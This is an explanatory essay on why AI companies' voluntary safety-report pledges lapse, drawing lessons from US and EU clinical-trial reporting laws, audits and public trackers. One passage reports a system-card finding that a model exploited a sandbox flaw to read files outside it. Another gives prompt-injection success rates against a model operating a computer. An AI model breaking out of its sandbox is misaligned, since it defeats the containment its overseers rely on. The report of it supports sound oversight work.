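# Why voluntary AI safety disclosure commitments lapse and what enforcement would fix it

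## What AI companies promised to publish, and the comparison with clinical trials

In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report on each significant new model that went beyond the state of the art. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, though it called the model its most capable yet (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

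Google's pledge was a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Governments have collected many such promises from developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Google alone promised to report publicly three times, first to the White House, then under a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023, and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Medicine has a much older version of the same duty. Whoever runs a clinical trial is supposed to publish the results, and US law has required this for many trials since 2007, so there are nearly two decades of evidence on what happens when people are expected to publish results they would sometimes rather withhold.

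### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

The model card is the oldest of these documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. Eight of the paper's nine authors listed Google addresses. The paper objected that people learned where a model failed only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and other researchers measured how much worse commercial face recognition systems performed on darker-skinned women only after she discovered that such systems did not detect her face. A model card would give buyers those figures in advance.

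The proposed card has nine sections, including basic details, intended uses, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues cared most about the results, which they wanted developers to break down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide poor results for some of them. They also gave developers some latitude from the start, accepting that a developer might be unable to describe its training data and writing that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

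*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, later proposed system cards as an overview of a whole product, covering its components, how they interact, and how the system uses people's data. AI companies now use the term for a long document that describes a model as deployed, including its safety tests and safeguards. Journalists often use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably. Here, "safety report" refers to both.

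A good safety report includes findings that a company's marketing would leave out. In its *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also reported that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic disclosed, too, that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it.

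Other findings are directly relevant to buyers. Anthropic's (2026) plain-language summaries on its Transparency Hub include results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, down from 83.2% for its predecessor. But the figure was 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen, which would matter to a firm planning to let it click through web pages unattended.

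The value of such numbers is clearest where nobody had them before. In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with evaluation details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the publication in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* as a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a handful of opaque tools. Co-author Margaret Mitchell had led the model card proposal eight years earlier.

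Even a detailed report has limits as evidence. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card itself. Companies' results are also hard to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that laboratories often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy, across all the models it releases, on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks and found several common elements. Companies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. They also describe how they will protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, how they will keep users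 from reaching dangerous capabilities, and when they would halt a deployment. Companies make promises about their methods in these frameworks, and outsiders can look in the report on a given model to see whether the company kept them.

### The promises made at the White House and in Seoul

Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments. In the sixth, the companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

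- the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities;
- significant limitations in performance that affect how people ought to use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

This was the only one of the eight commitments in which the companies agreed to make such information public, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

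The Seoul promises date from 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included all seven of the original White House companies, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

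 The full wording survives in an archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

At Seoul, the companies mainly promised to publish a safety framework. In paragraph VII they also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their other promises about assessing and managing risk. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in judging the risks of their models. They reaffirmed the practice of publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and proper uses, but did not include the White House list of what a report should contain.

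### Which models, by when, in how much detail

The July 2023 promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, it would let a company in second place release model after model without ever owing a report. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. That closes one gap, but a cheaper or smaller model is still not covered, however many people use it. Neither version includes a way to measure "overall more powerful". At Seoul the companies defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them counts.

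The terms "significant" and "public release" also allow companies to withhold reports. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental", although anyone could already use the model for free. The White House wording also requires no report for a model that a company uses only internally, whatever its abilities.

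The sixth commitment sets no deadline for publication. The preamble to the July text describes a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public, and to publish the results of the assessments, so one could infer that the report is due at launch. But a company could answer that it had promised to test before release and to publish at some point. The Seoul text sets a deadline for the frameworks, which the companies were to publish by the next summit, in France in early 2025, but not for information about individual models.

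The companies kept the most discretion over how much detail to publish. At the White House they promised results on dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". At Seoul they exempted anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both exceptions are partly reasonable, since a safety report should not help anyone make a pathogen. But each company decides what to withhold, and outsiders cannot check that decision without seeing the withheld material. The Seoul signatories agreed to share more with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". Because Paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

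When Wang and colleagues tried to score the companies on the White House commitments, they judged that the wording gave no decidable criteria for when a company had done enough. They had to break the public-reporting promise into seven yes-or-no questions of their own. In 2023 the drafters had no settled set of safety tests to write into a promise, and the commitments themselves describe safety evaluation as an open area of research. This excuses the vagueness about what to report more than it excuses the lack of a deadline.

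### Why an unreported trial does harm

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to the new treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo (an inert look-alike), and then measure how each group fares. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or other body responsible for the trial, chooses the main outcome in advance.

Doctors, or the people who write their guidelines, usually pool the results of all the trials they can find, so missing trials can distort their conclusions. Suppose sponsors run ten trials of equal size on a new painkiller. In four, the drug beats placebo by 5 points on a 100-point pain scale, and in the other six it makes no difference. The average benefit is (4 × 5 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 2 points, perhaps too little for a patient to notice. If the sponsors publish only the four successes, even a doctor who carefully reads every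 published trial will find a benefit of 5 points, though nobody has falsified any data.

The same selection can also hide side effects. Patients then take a drug that is less effective or more harmful than their doctors believe, and may miss out on a better one. The trial's volunteers took a risk to produce knowledge that was never published, and other researchers, unaware that the idea has already failed, may repeat the experiment on new volunteers.

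AI developers are in a similar position to trial sponsors. They run the tests, learn the results first and stand to lose sales if the results are bad. A company that checked a model for twelve hazards and published only the eight reassuring results would mislead its customers just as the painkiller's sponsors misled doctors. Mitchell and colleagues also drew on medicine, likening model cards to a reporting standard for medical prediction models and citing drugs that had led to overdosing in women because the trials had enrolled only men.

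The comparison is imperfect because outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, far more cheaply than anyone can repeat a drug trial. But Anthropic's card draws on tests of a version without safeguards and on monitoring of the model's use inside the company, neither of which a customer could reproduce. Medicine is most useful as a comparison because its reporting duty covers defined trials and sets deadlines, so auditors have been able to count who reported, who reported late and who never did.

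### Four ways a report can fail

The simplest disclosure failure is to publish no report at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests in private, and not every gap is a broken promise, since only one of the nine, Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI), was among the original Seoul signatories. A company can also publish some documents but omit others it promised. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law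 with latest model releases* (2026).

The pledges set no due date for reports on individual models, so a report counts as late here if it was published after the model's public release. The companies never explicitly agreed to this convention, but it is reasonable because people start relying on a model the day they can use it. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the Chinese releases, but only nine of those had results available by launch. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the release.

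Thin reports are harder to identify, because someone has to decide what a full report would contain. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives an example from Meta. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, including the 67% that came from one web collection. For Llama 2 it disclosed only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". That is a step backwards by the standard of the 2018 model card proposal, but not a failure under the White House promise, which doesn't list training data among the things a report should include.

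A report can also be on time and long but apply a different standard from the one the company publicly set itself. Similarly, a clinical trial's sponsor may register one main outcome and then report on another. Critics can make the same mistake by faulting a company for missing a standard it never adopted, and it is not always easy to tell which has happened. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project argued that the company had not applied the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI's safety report, released with the model, said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which OpenAI believed the model lacked. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and also that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

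## The US law on reporting clinical-trial results

For clinical trials, Congress settled most of what the AI pledges leave open. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) defines which trials must be reported, sets a one-year deadline, prescribes the contents of reports and allows fines of $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation. Even so, sponsors have posted only about four in ten reports on time, and careful people still disagree about how many are missing.

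### Which trials owe a report

The law covers "applicable clinical trials". These trials must be interventional, meaning that researchers give people a treatment instead of only observing them. They must study a drug, a biological product (such as a vaccine or an antibody) or a medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. They must also have at least one of the three links to the United States listed in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* (Marin dos Santos and Atallah, 2015): a trial site in the country, an FDA application to investigate the product, or a product that a US factory makes and exports for research. Phase 1 trials, the small first tests of a drug in people, are exempt, as are small feasibility studies of devices.

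The law leaves out most research on people. A trial of a surgical technique, an anti-smoking programme or a talking therapy would probably be exempt, according to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a guide to the public website where Oxford's Bennett Institute lists overdue trials. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry where sponsors post their plans and results, held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), by a former FDA commissioner and three FDA officials, estimates that the law covers under 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. Doctors also use evidence from exempt trials, so even perfect compliance would leave large gaps in what they can read.

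Each covered trial has one responsible party. This is normally the sponsor, who may pass the duty to the trial's lead investigator.

### The one-year clock and what stops it

Sponsors must report summary results within a year of the primary completion date, even if the trial continues for years afterwards. The primary completion date is the day researchers measure the last participant for the trial's main outcome. For example, a cancer trial might measure tumour size at six months as its main outcome, then follow the patients for five more years to see how long they live. The sponsor must report the tumour results within a year of the last six-month scan and can add the survival results later. A sponsor cannot avoid the deadline by leaving an estimated completion date in the registry, because the deadline then runs from the estimate.

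Sponsors report results in standard tables. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors* lists the contents: how many participants entered and left at each stage, their characteristics at the start, the main and secondary outcomes with any appropriate statistical tests, and the adverse events. Sponsors must also submit the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan. Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, then check the submission for quality.

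Publishing a journal article does not satisfy the law. The Bennett Institute defends this rule, arguing that journals often let researchers misreport the outcomes they chose in advance and that articles contain less complete safety data than the registry's tables. Zarin and colleagues (2016) call the tables a "floor", and sponsors may post more, post earlier, or post results for trials the law doesn't cover.

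A sponsor can delay reporting if the trial supports the approval of a new product, or of a new use for an existing one, and the sponsor files a certificate before the results are due. Califf and colleagues put the maximum delay at two years after the primary completion date, whereas the Bennett Institute puts it at three. Clinical Leader (2016), a trade magazine, reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told a senator that year that some deadlines ran to three years, which matches the longer limit. Sponsors may also request a waiver, or an extension for "good cause".

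DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, examined 1,354 requests to delay reporting results in January 2021 and found that sponsors had filed about a third of them after the deadline. Half of those were at least 72 days late.

### What the 2016 Final Rule clarified

For the law's first decade, outsiders could not reliably tell which trials it covered. In 2012, Prayle and colleagues found that 22% of 738 trials had reported results within 12 months, but the FDA rejected the finding, saying the method was flawed. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) used an algorithm built with advice from the National Library of Medicine to identify 13,327 trials that were highly likely to be covered. Only 13.4% of them had reported within 12 months.

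The government settled many of these disputes with a regulation known as the Final Rule, published in September 2016 and effective from 18 January 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) write that the rule's criteria are unambiguous and correspond directly to fields in the registry. A computer program could now read a trial's entry and work out, in most cases, whether the trial was covered and when its results were due. DeVito and colleagues also judged that both earlier studies had wrongly, if understandably, counted trials that were not required to report results.

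The Final Rule also covered products that the FDA had not approved. NIH had said in its 2016 letter that results for such products might never be due. Under the rule, a sponsor can delay reporting those results by submitting a certificate, but it must still report them eventually.

Trials that began before January 2017 and reached primary completion afterwards lack some of the new fields in their registry entries, so the rule uses separate criteria to identify them and classes them as "probable" applicable clinical trials. NIH leaders still expected "rapid increases" in reporting, according to *Trial transparency* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

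### The 2020 audit

In the *Lancet*, DeVito and colleagues published the first assessment of compliance with the rule. They wrote software that applied the rule's criteria to every entry in the registry, and ran their main analysis on the data for 16 September 2019. Of 316,342 registered trials, they removed 294,817 that the law did not cover, 16,650 whose results were not yet due and 666 with a delay certificate. That left 4,209 trials whose results were due.

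The researchers made choices that mostly favour sponsors. They excluded trials when missing data made it unclear whether results were due, and assumed the latest possible deadline when only the day of the month was missing. They also counted results as reported once the sponsor had submitted them, even if the registry's staff were still checking them.

Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523, for an overall reporting rate of 63.8%. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline. Submissions rose steeply as the due date approached, so the deadline evidently mattered to many sponsors, including some who narrowly missed it.

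Companies reported results more reliably than universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. After adjusting for differences such as trial phase and location, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times as high, and its odds of reporting at all were 1.62 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if a university trial had a 30% chance of reporting on time, a similar company trial would have about a 57% chance. US government bodies had the lowest on-time rate of any sponsor group, at 31.4%.

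The pattern reversed after the deadline, when overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. University teams that miss the date may often just be slow, while companies that miss it may more often have decided not to publish, but the audit did not test this.

Experience made an even larger difference than the type of sponsor. In their 2021 follow-up, DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors with at least 988 registered trials had reported 66.5% of their due trials on time, compared with 19.4% for sponsors with 11 or fewer. An organisation that runs hundreds of trials can employ people to track the deadlines, but a researcher running a single trial may be filling in the tables for the first time.

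The predicted rapid increase did not last. The on-time rate levelled off in July 2018, six months after the first results fell due, and has hardly changed in later data. *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007*, a consultancy poster by Long and Fox, extended the series to September 2022. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later figure from the Bennett Institute's tracker. The paper describes this figure as the share of trials that reported within one year, but it is almost twice any on-time rate in the other studies and is consistent with their any-time rates, so the table treats it as an any-time rate.

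| Date of data | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at any time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | DeVito and colleagues |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% | DeVito and Goldacre |
| September 2022 | 13,914 | 37.5% to 40.9%, depending on the year | 73.5% | Long and Fox |
| April 2025 | 25,691 | not given | 78.0% | Malički and colleagues |

The rising any-time rate is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. A trial that was a month overdue in 2019 had years to report its results by 2025, so the rate would tend to rise even if each new group of sponsors behaved like the last. The on-time rate does not have this problem, because whether a trial reported on time is fixed once its deadline passes. Long and Fox also found a median time to submission of 480 days, compared with 424 in the *Lancet* audit.

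### Two counts of what is missing in 2026

In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had just messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, compares the FDA's figure with the independent tracker's, which was 21.5%.

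Much of the gap may come from trials that are allowed to report late. In a statement to the magazine *Undark*, quoted by TranspariMED, the FDA said it had searched for trials that were likely to be covered, were more than a year past primary completion and had submitted no results. The tracker is more lenient, because it waits a further 30 days before calling a trial overdue and assumes that every delay certificate lasts the full two additional years. *The FDA and trial results*, from Citeline, which sells services to trial sponsors, says the FDA's messages seem to have reached some sponsors with valid certificates and others whose results were still in quality control.

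The 2019 data show roughly how much the certificates alone could change the unreported share. DeVito and colleagues excluded the 666 trials that had a certificate and found that 1,523 of the remaining 4,209, or 36.2%, were unreported. Including those 666 trials and counting them all as unreported would have raised the figure to (1,523 + 666) / (4,209 + 666), or 44.9%. The difference of almost nine points is about the size of the gap in 2026. This calculation assumes that none of the 666 had reported early, and it doesn't prove that the FDA counted this way.

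The two organisations probably also looked at different sets of trials. In April 2025 the tracker listed 5,652 trials with overdue results, far more than the roughly 3,000 in the FDA's messages. If the FDA wrote about every such trial it found, it analysed only about 10,000 trials (3,000 / 0.296), less than half the tracker's total. It may have included only the trials most clearly covered by the law, or it may have written about only some of those with missing results. The FDA's higher percentage does not imply that it found more of them.

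If delay certificates do explain most of the gap, the tracker's 21.5% is closer to the share of sponsors' reports that are unlawfully missing, while the FDA's 29.6% is closer to the share of results that a doctor would look for and not find.

### Whether the law raised reporting

According to TranspariMED, the FDA had never fined a sponsor under the law by the time of the 2026 messages. The record therefore shows what a legal duty achieves when the penalty is never imposed. The obvious test is to compare trials the law covers with trials it does not.

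Marin dos Santos and Atallah compared reporting rates for trials of five best-selling antibody drugs, grouped by completion date and by whether the law covered them. Among trials that finished after the law, 40 of the 57 it covered (70.2%) had results in the registry, compared with 31 of the 87 that were exempt (35.6%). Only 6 of the 44 trials that finished before the law (13.6%) had posted results, but that is a poor baseline because the registry did not accept results until 2008. The comparison between covered and exempt trials is more informative because it holds the drugs and years roughly constant, though the samples are small and the exempt trials would have included more early-phase and foreign ones.

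The California study has a larger sample but a looser comparison. Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017, and found results in the registry for 46%. They compared this with a rate of about 77% for trials under federal mandates, and concluded that such mandates seem to increase reporting even when nobody imposes the fines.

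That is a gap of 31 percentage points, but the law doesn't account for all of it. The 77% comes from trials across the whole country, including those run by drug companies with staff dedicated to reporting results. The California sample consists of university-linked trials, over half of them without a phase, such as studies of devices or behavioural treatments. Most of the California trials also finished before the Final Rule took effect. Malički and colleagues warn against reading their results as a measure of legal compliance, since only 92 of their trials fell under the law. Of those 92, 65 had reported late, but only nine were still overdue in January 2025. This suggests that the law is better at getting results reported eventually than at getting them reported on time, but 92 trials from one state are thin evidence.

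Registry figures also overstate how much the public loses when a trial is exempt, because many university researchers publish in journals and never fill in the registry's tables. In the California sample, 84% of trials had reported results in some form when articles, conference abstracts and posters were counted too. Among the antibody trials, 12 of the 87 exempt ones (14%) had neither a journal article nor a registry entry, compared with 3 of the 57 covered ones (5%). Covered trials still did better, but part of the law's effect was to change where results appear.

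Comparisons over time have a different weakness, because other pressures to report results were growing in the same years. Malički and colleagues looked back at an older study of trials that finished between 2007 and 2010. At Stanford, 3% of those trials had posted results within two years, compared with 39% of the trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, few of which the law covered. At the University of California, San Francisco, the share rose only from 16% to 22%. The law may have led Stanford to set up a system that handles every trial, in which case comparing covered with exempt trials understates the law's effect. But researchers' attitudes may have been changing anyway, in which case a before-and-after comparison overstates it.

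The same problem affects the best-placed study of the Final Rule. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, co-wrote a comparison of reporting before and after 2017 and summarised it in an article for the agency (*FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*). Reporting had improved, particularly for trials with NIH funding, though many trials still did not comply. But NIH began to require results from the trials it funds on the day the Final Rule took effect, so the improvement in those trials may be due as much to NIH's requirement as to the Final Rule.

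Further evidence suggests that the law had a real effect. TranspariMED's *Study: 39% of U.S. clinical trial results are not made public* describes a random sample of 400 US trials, in which company-funded trials were the least likely to have results published anywhere. Among the covered trials in the *Lancet* audit, however, companies had a better record than universities. If companies were simply more diligent, they should have led in both studies. The studies differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at most. Still, most of the evidence points the same way, and the law probably had some effect. The size of that effect is unclear because nobody assigned trials to be covered or exempt at random.

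### The cost of unclear coverage

Every count above depends on first deciding which trials the law covers. The Bennett Institute complains that the registry's staff know which trials are covered, or "applicable clinical trials", but do not publish this, so outsiders have to infer it from other fields. Some of those fields are confidential, such as whether a trial is part of an application to the FDA to investigate a new device. When a confidential field would have determined whether the law covered a trial, DeVito and colleagues left the trial out to avoid wrongly accusing its sponsor.

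Enforcement is slow even though the FDA can see the confidential material. According to Califf and colleagues, the agency has to gather evidence that a trial is covered before enforcing the law, and it consults protocols, study reports and registry entries that are not yet public. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. TranspariMED blames the drafting of the law for the need to search each trial's files, which it regards as a key barrier to enforcement.

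Because covered trials are a minority, even a low error rate can wrongly flag many exempt studies. Suppose 150 of 1,000 registered studies are covered, the upper limit of the FDA officials' estimate. A screening method that correctly finds all 150 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 850 will add about 42 exempt studies to the list. More than a fifth of the listed studies would then be exempt, and an official who sent a formal accusation to the sponsor of each listed study would face many justified complaints.

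This helps to explain why the FDA chose mass email in 2026. It told *Undark* that automated messages would make the most of its existing resources, whereas formal action requires a case-by-case review. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the messages will lead sponsors to publish hundreds of missing results, leaving FDA staff far fewer trials to review by hand. One drawback is that some sponsors who had complied also received a reminder.

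The uncertainty also hurts sponsors. In interviews that Califf and colleagues cite, trial staff said their main difficulty was confusion about the requirements and how to submit results. An AI company deciding whether its new model is "significant" under the White House pledge has even less guidance.

Califf and colleagues suggest that institutions report the results of all their trials, whether or not the law covers them, so that no one has to determine which trials are covered. The Final Rule already provides a more modest remedy by holding sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their registry entries. DeVito and colleagues point out that if a trial looks overdue only because its entry is out of date, the sponsor is still in breach for failing to update it. An auditor can therefore rely on the entry as written and leave the sponsor to correct it.

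## Public trackers of overdue trial results

On 19 February 2018 AllTrials, a campaign for the publication of every trial's results, opened a website that names sponsors in breach of the US reporting law. Brennan (2018), in *Tracking FDAAA Noncompliance*, reported that the campaign also sent the head of the FDA an open letter asking for fines. The site is the FDAAA TrialsTracker, the Bennett Institute tracker that supplied several of the counts above. The FDA publishes no such list itself, according to the site's home page, the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*

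### How the software decides that a trial is overdue

The software infers from each trial's public registry entry whether the law covers it. *Why is this trial due to report?* (Bennett Institute, 2018) applies the rules to a real trial field by field. An invented trial that began after the Final Rule took effect shows the same steps.

Suppose a university hospital in Ohio tests an approved migraine drug against a placebo. It enrols the first patient on 5 March 2018 and measures the last one for the main outcome on 10 June 2021.

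1. The software reads the start date. Because it falls after 18 January 2017, the Final Rule's own criteria apply, and not the separate set for older trials.
2. It checks whether the law covers the trial. The entry gives the study type as interventional, the phase as 4 and the purpose as treatment, so none of the exemptions applies. The hospital has also answered "yes" to the question of whether the FDA regulates the drug. The registry's staff told the Bennett Institute that a "yes" there implies one of the law's three links to the United States.
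3. It computes the due date. A year after primary completion is 10 June 2022, and a 30-day margin for administrative delays moves the date to 10 July.
4. On 11 July it looks for posted results, then for results that are still in quality control, then for a delay certificate. It finds none of these and lists the trial as overdue under the hospital's name.

If the hospital had held a certificate, the software would not have marked the trial overdue until the summer of 2024, because the Bennett Institute cannot tell from the registry which kind of extension a sponsor has. If the hospital submits its tables in September 2022, the label changes to "reported (late)". If it then cancels the submission during quality control, the trial is listed as overdue again, with a note that the sponsor cancelled its results.

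The site then counts each sponsor's overdue trials, ranks the sponsors by name and estimates the fines the FDA could have imposed.

The newer "FDA-regulated" field was optional for older trials, and the team at first counted only those that listed a US site. This missed trials whose entries list no site at all. In March 2019 the team began using the field wherever a sponsor had filled it in, as the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker* (2019) describes. The number of due trials rose overnight from 2,639 to 2,726, while the share with results changed by at most one percentage point. The earlier, more cautious rule had missed some overdue trials but had little effect on the overall rate.

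### The European tracker and its founding audit

Trackers have much less to infer under European rules. Sponsors of drug trials in EU countries must list them on the EU Clinical Trials Register and post results there within 12 months of completion. The rule applies retroactively to trials registered since 2004, with a final compliance date of 21 December 2016. The main exemption is for phase 1 trials outside children's medicine.

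Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, downloaded the whole register in January 2018. Of the 7,274 trials whose results were clearly due, 3,601 (49.5%) had results posted. Companies had reported results for 68.1% of their due trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for only 11.0%. The reporting rate was 77.9% for the quarter of trials whose sponsors ran the most research and 18.4% for the quarter whose sponsors ran the least.

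Some trials with no results on the registry had reported them elsewhere. Goldacre and colleagues searched by hand for a random 100 of these trials. They found results for 46 in journals and five in other documents, and none for the other 49.

The bigger difficulty was that the register was missing completion dates. Of 11,531 trials that every participating country listed as finished, 3,392 had no completion date, so nobody could tell when their results were due. Only 22.1% of the otherwise eligible trials in this group had results, which suggests that the true reporting rate was below 49.5%. A European sponsor could also stay off the overdue list by never entering a date. The US law closes that gap by counting the deadline from the sponsor's estimated completion date.

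The audit came with a website, the EU TrialsTracker, which repeats the analysis every month. Each sponsor has a page showing its reporting rate, rank and every unreported trial. Goldacre and colleagues hoped the ranking would push organisations to report. They also meant the list of unreported trials to help sponsors such as universities, which may not know which results they owe.

Many institutions did not know the state of their own reporting records. Síle Lane of AllTrials told a parliamentary hearing in October 2019 that dozens of institutions had written back to say that a listed trial was not theirs, had never started or had ended early (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). Lane said that at most institutions no one person had been responsible for the reporting record.

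### British universities and the parliamentary committee

Politicians were pressing British universities before the European tracker went live in September 2018. That May, the universities minister, Sam Gyimah, had told them to "sort it out", according to TranspariMED (2018). In its report *Research integrity* (2018), published on 30 October, the Commons committee urged every university to aim for full compliance.

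The following January the Oxford team published the Bennett Institute's *Trial Reporting at UK Universities* (2019), in effect a national league table. Of 148 universities, 41 were listed as sponsors on the European register, and 28 of those had at least one trial with results due. A day later, the Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data in Letters* (2019) reported that the committee's chair, Norman Lamb, had written to all 41. In each letter he quoted the university's figures from the tracker, linked to its page, and said the committee might call in universities that continued to perform badly.

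Lane told the October hearing that in January universities had reported about 60% of their due trials, and NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, about 35%. By late October the rates were 72% and 56%, according to TranspariMED's *UK parliament to grill universities over missing clinical trial results* (2019). Universities had posted 293 results in a matter of months, compared with 173 in all of 2014 to 2018. The percentages understate this work because the British medicines regulator was also correcting old entries that wrongly showed finished trials as ongoing, which would have added to the number due.

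*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 major universities for longer. The average university had reported 29% of its due trials in October 2018 and 91% in June 2021. But this average gives Liverpool, with one due trial in 2018, the same weight as Dundee, with 61. Adding up the trials in the paper's table gives a smaller but still large rise, from 119 of 232 (51%) to 737 of 796 (93%).

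All of these rates count results reported at any time, however late, so they reflect the universities clearing a backlog, some of it many years old. They don't measure whether the universities now report new trials on time. That is hard to find out from this register because Britain has left the EU, and results from British trials still running in January 2021 never fall due there. Keestra and colleagues found some reason for doubt, since the universities' written policies changed less than their reporting did. By 2020, only six of the 20 fully met the World Health Organization's standards for registering and reporting trials.

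### The list or the letters

The letters carried the tracker's figures and went out four months after it launched, so British data alone cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the committee. Other countries offer a rough comparison, because the same website ranks sponsors across Europe but Lamb wrote only to British ones. Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues (2022), in *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting*, compared large non-commercial sponsors before the tracker's launch and more than two years after it. Some of the countries they covered were:

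| Country | Major sponsors | Reported by January 2018 | Reported by May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 14 | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 768 of 814 (94.4%) |
| Belgium | 3 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 90 of 130 (69.2%) |
| Germany | 5 | 1 of 151 (0.7%) | 133 of 230 (57.8%) |
| Denmark | 3 | 17 of 201 (8.5%) | 142 of 359 (39.6%) |
| Netherlands | 6 | 0 of 21 (0%) | 20 of 95 (21.1%) |
| France | 3 | 0 of 14 (0%) | 1 of 57 (1.8%) |
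| Spain | 2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |

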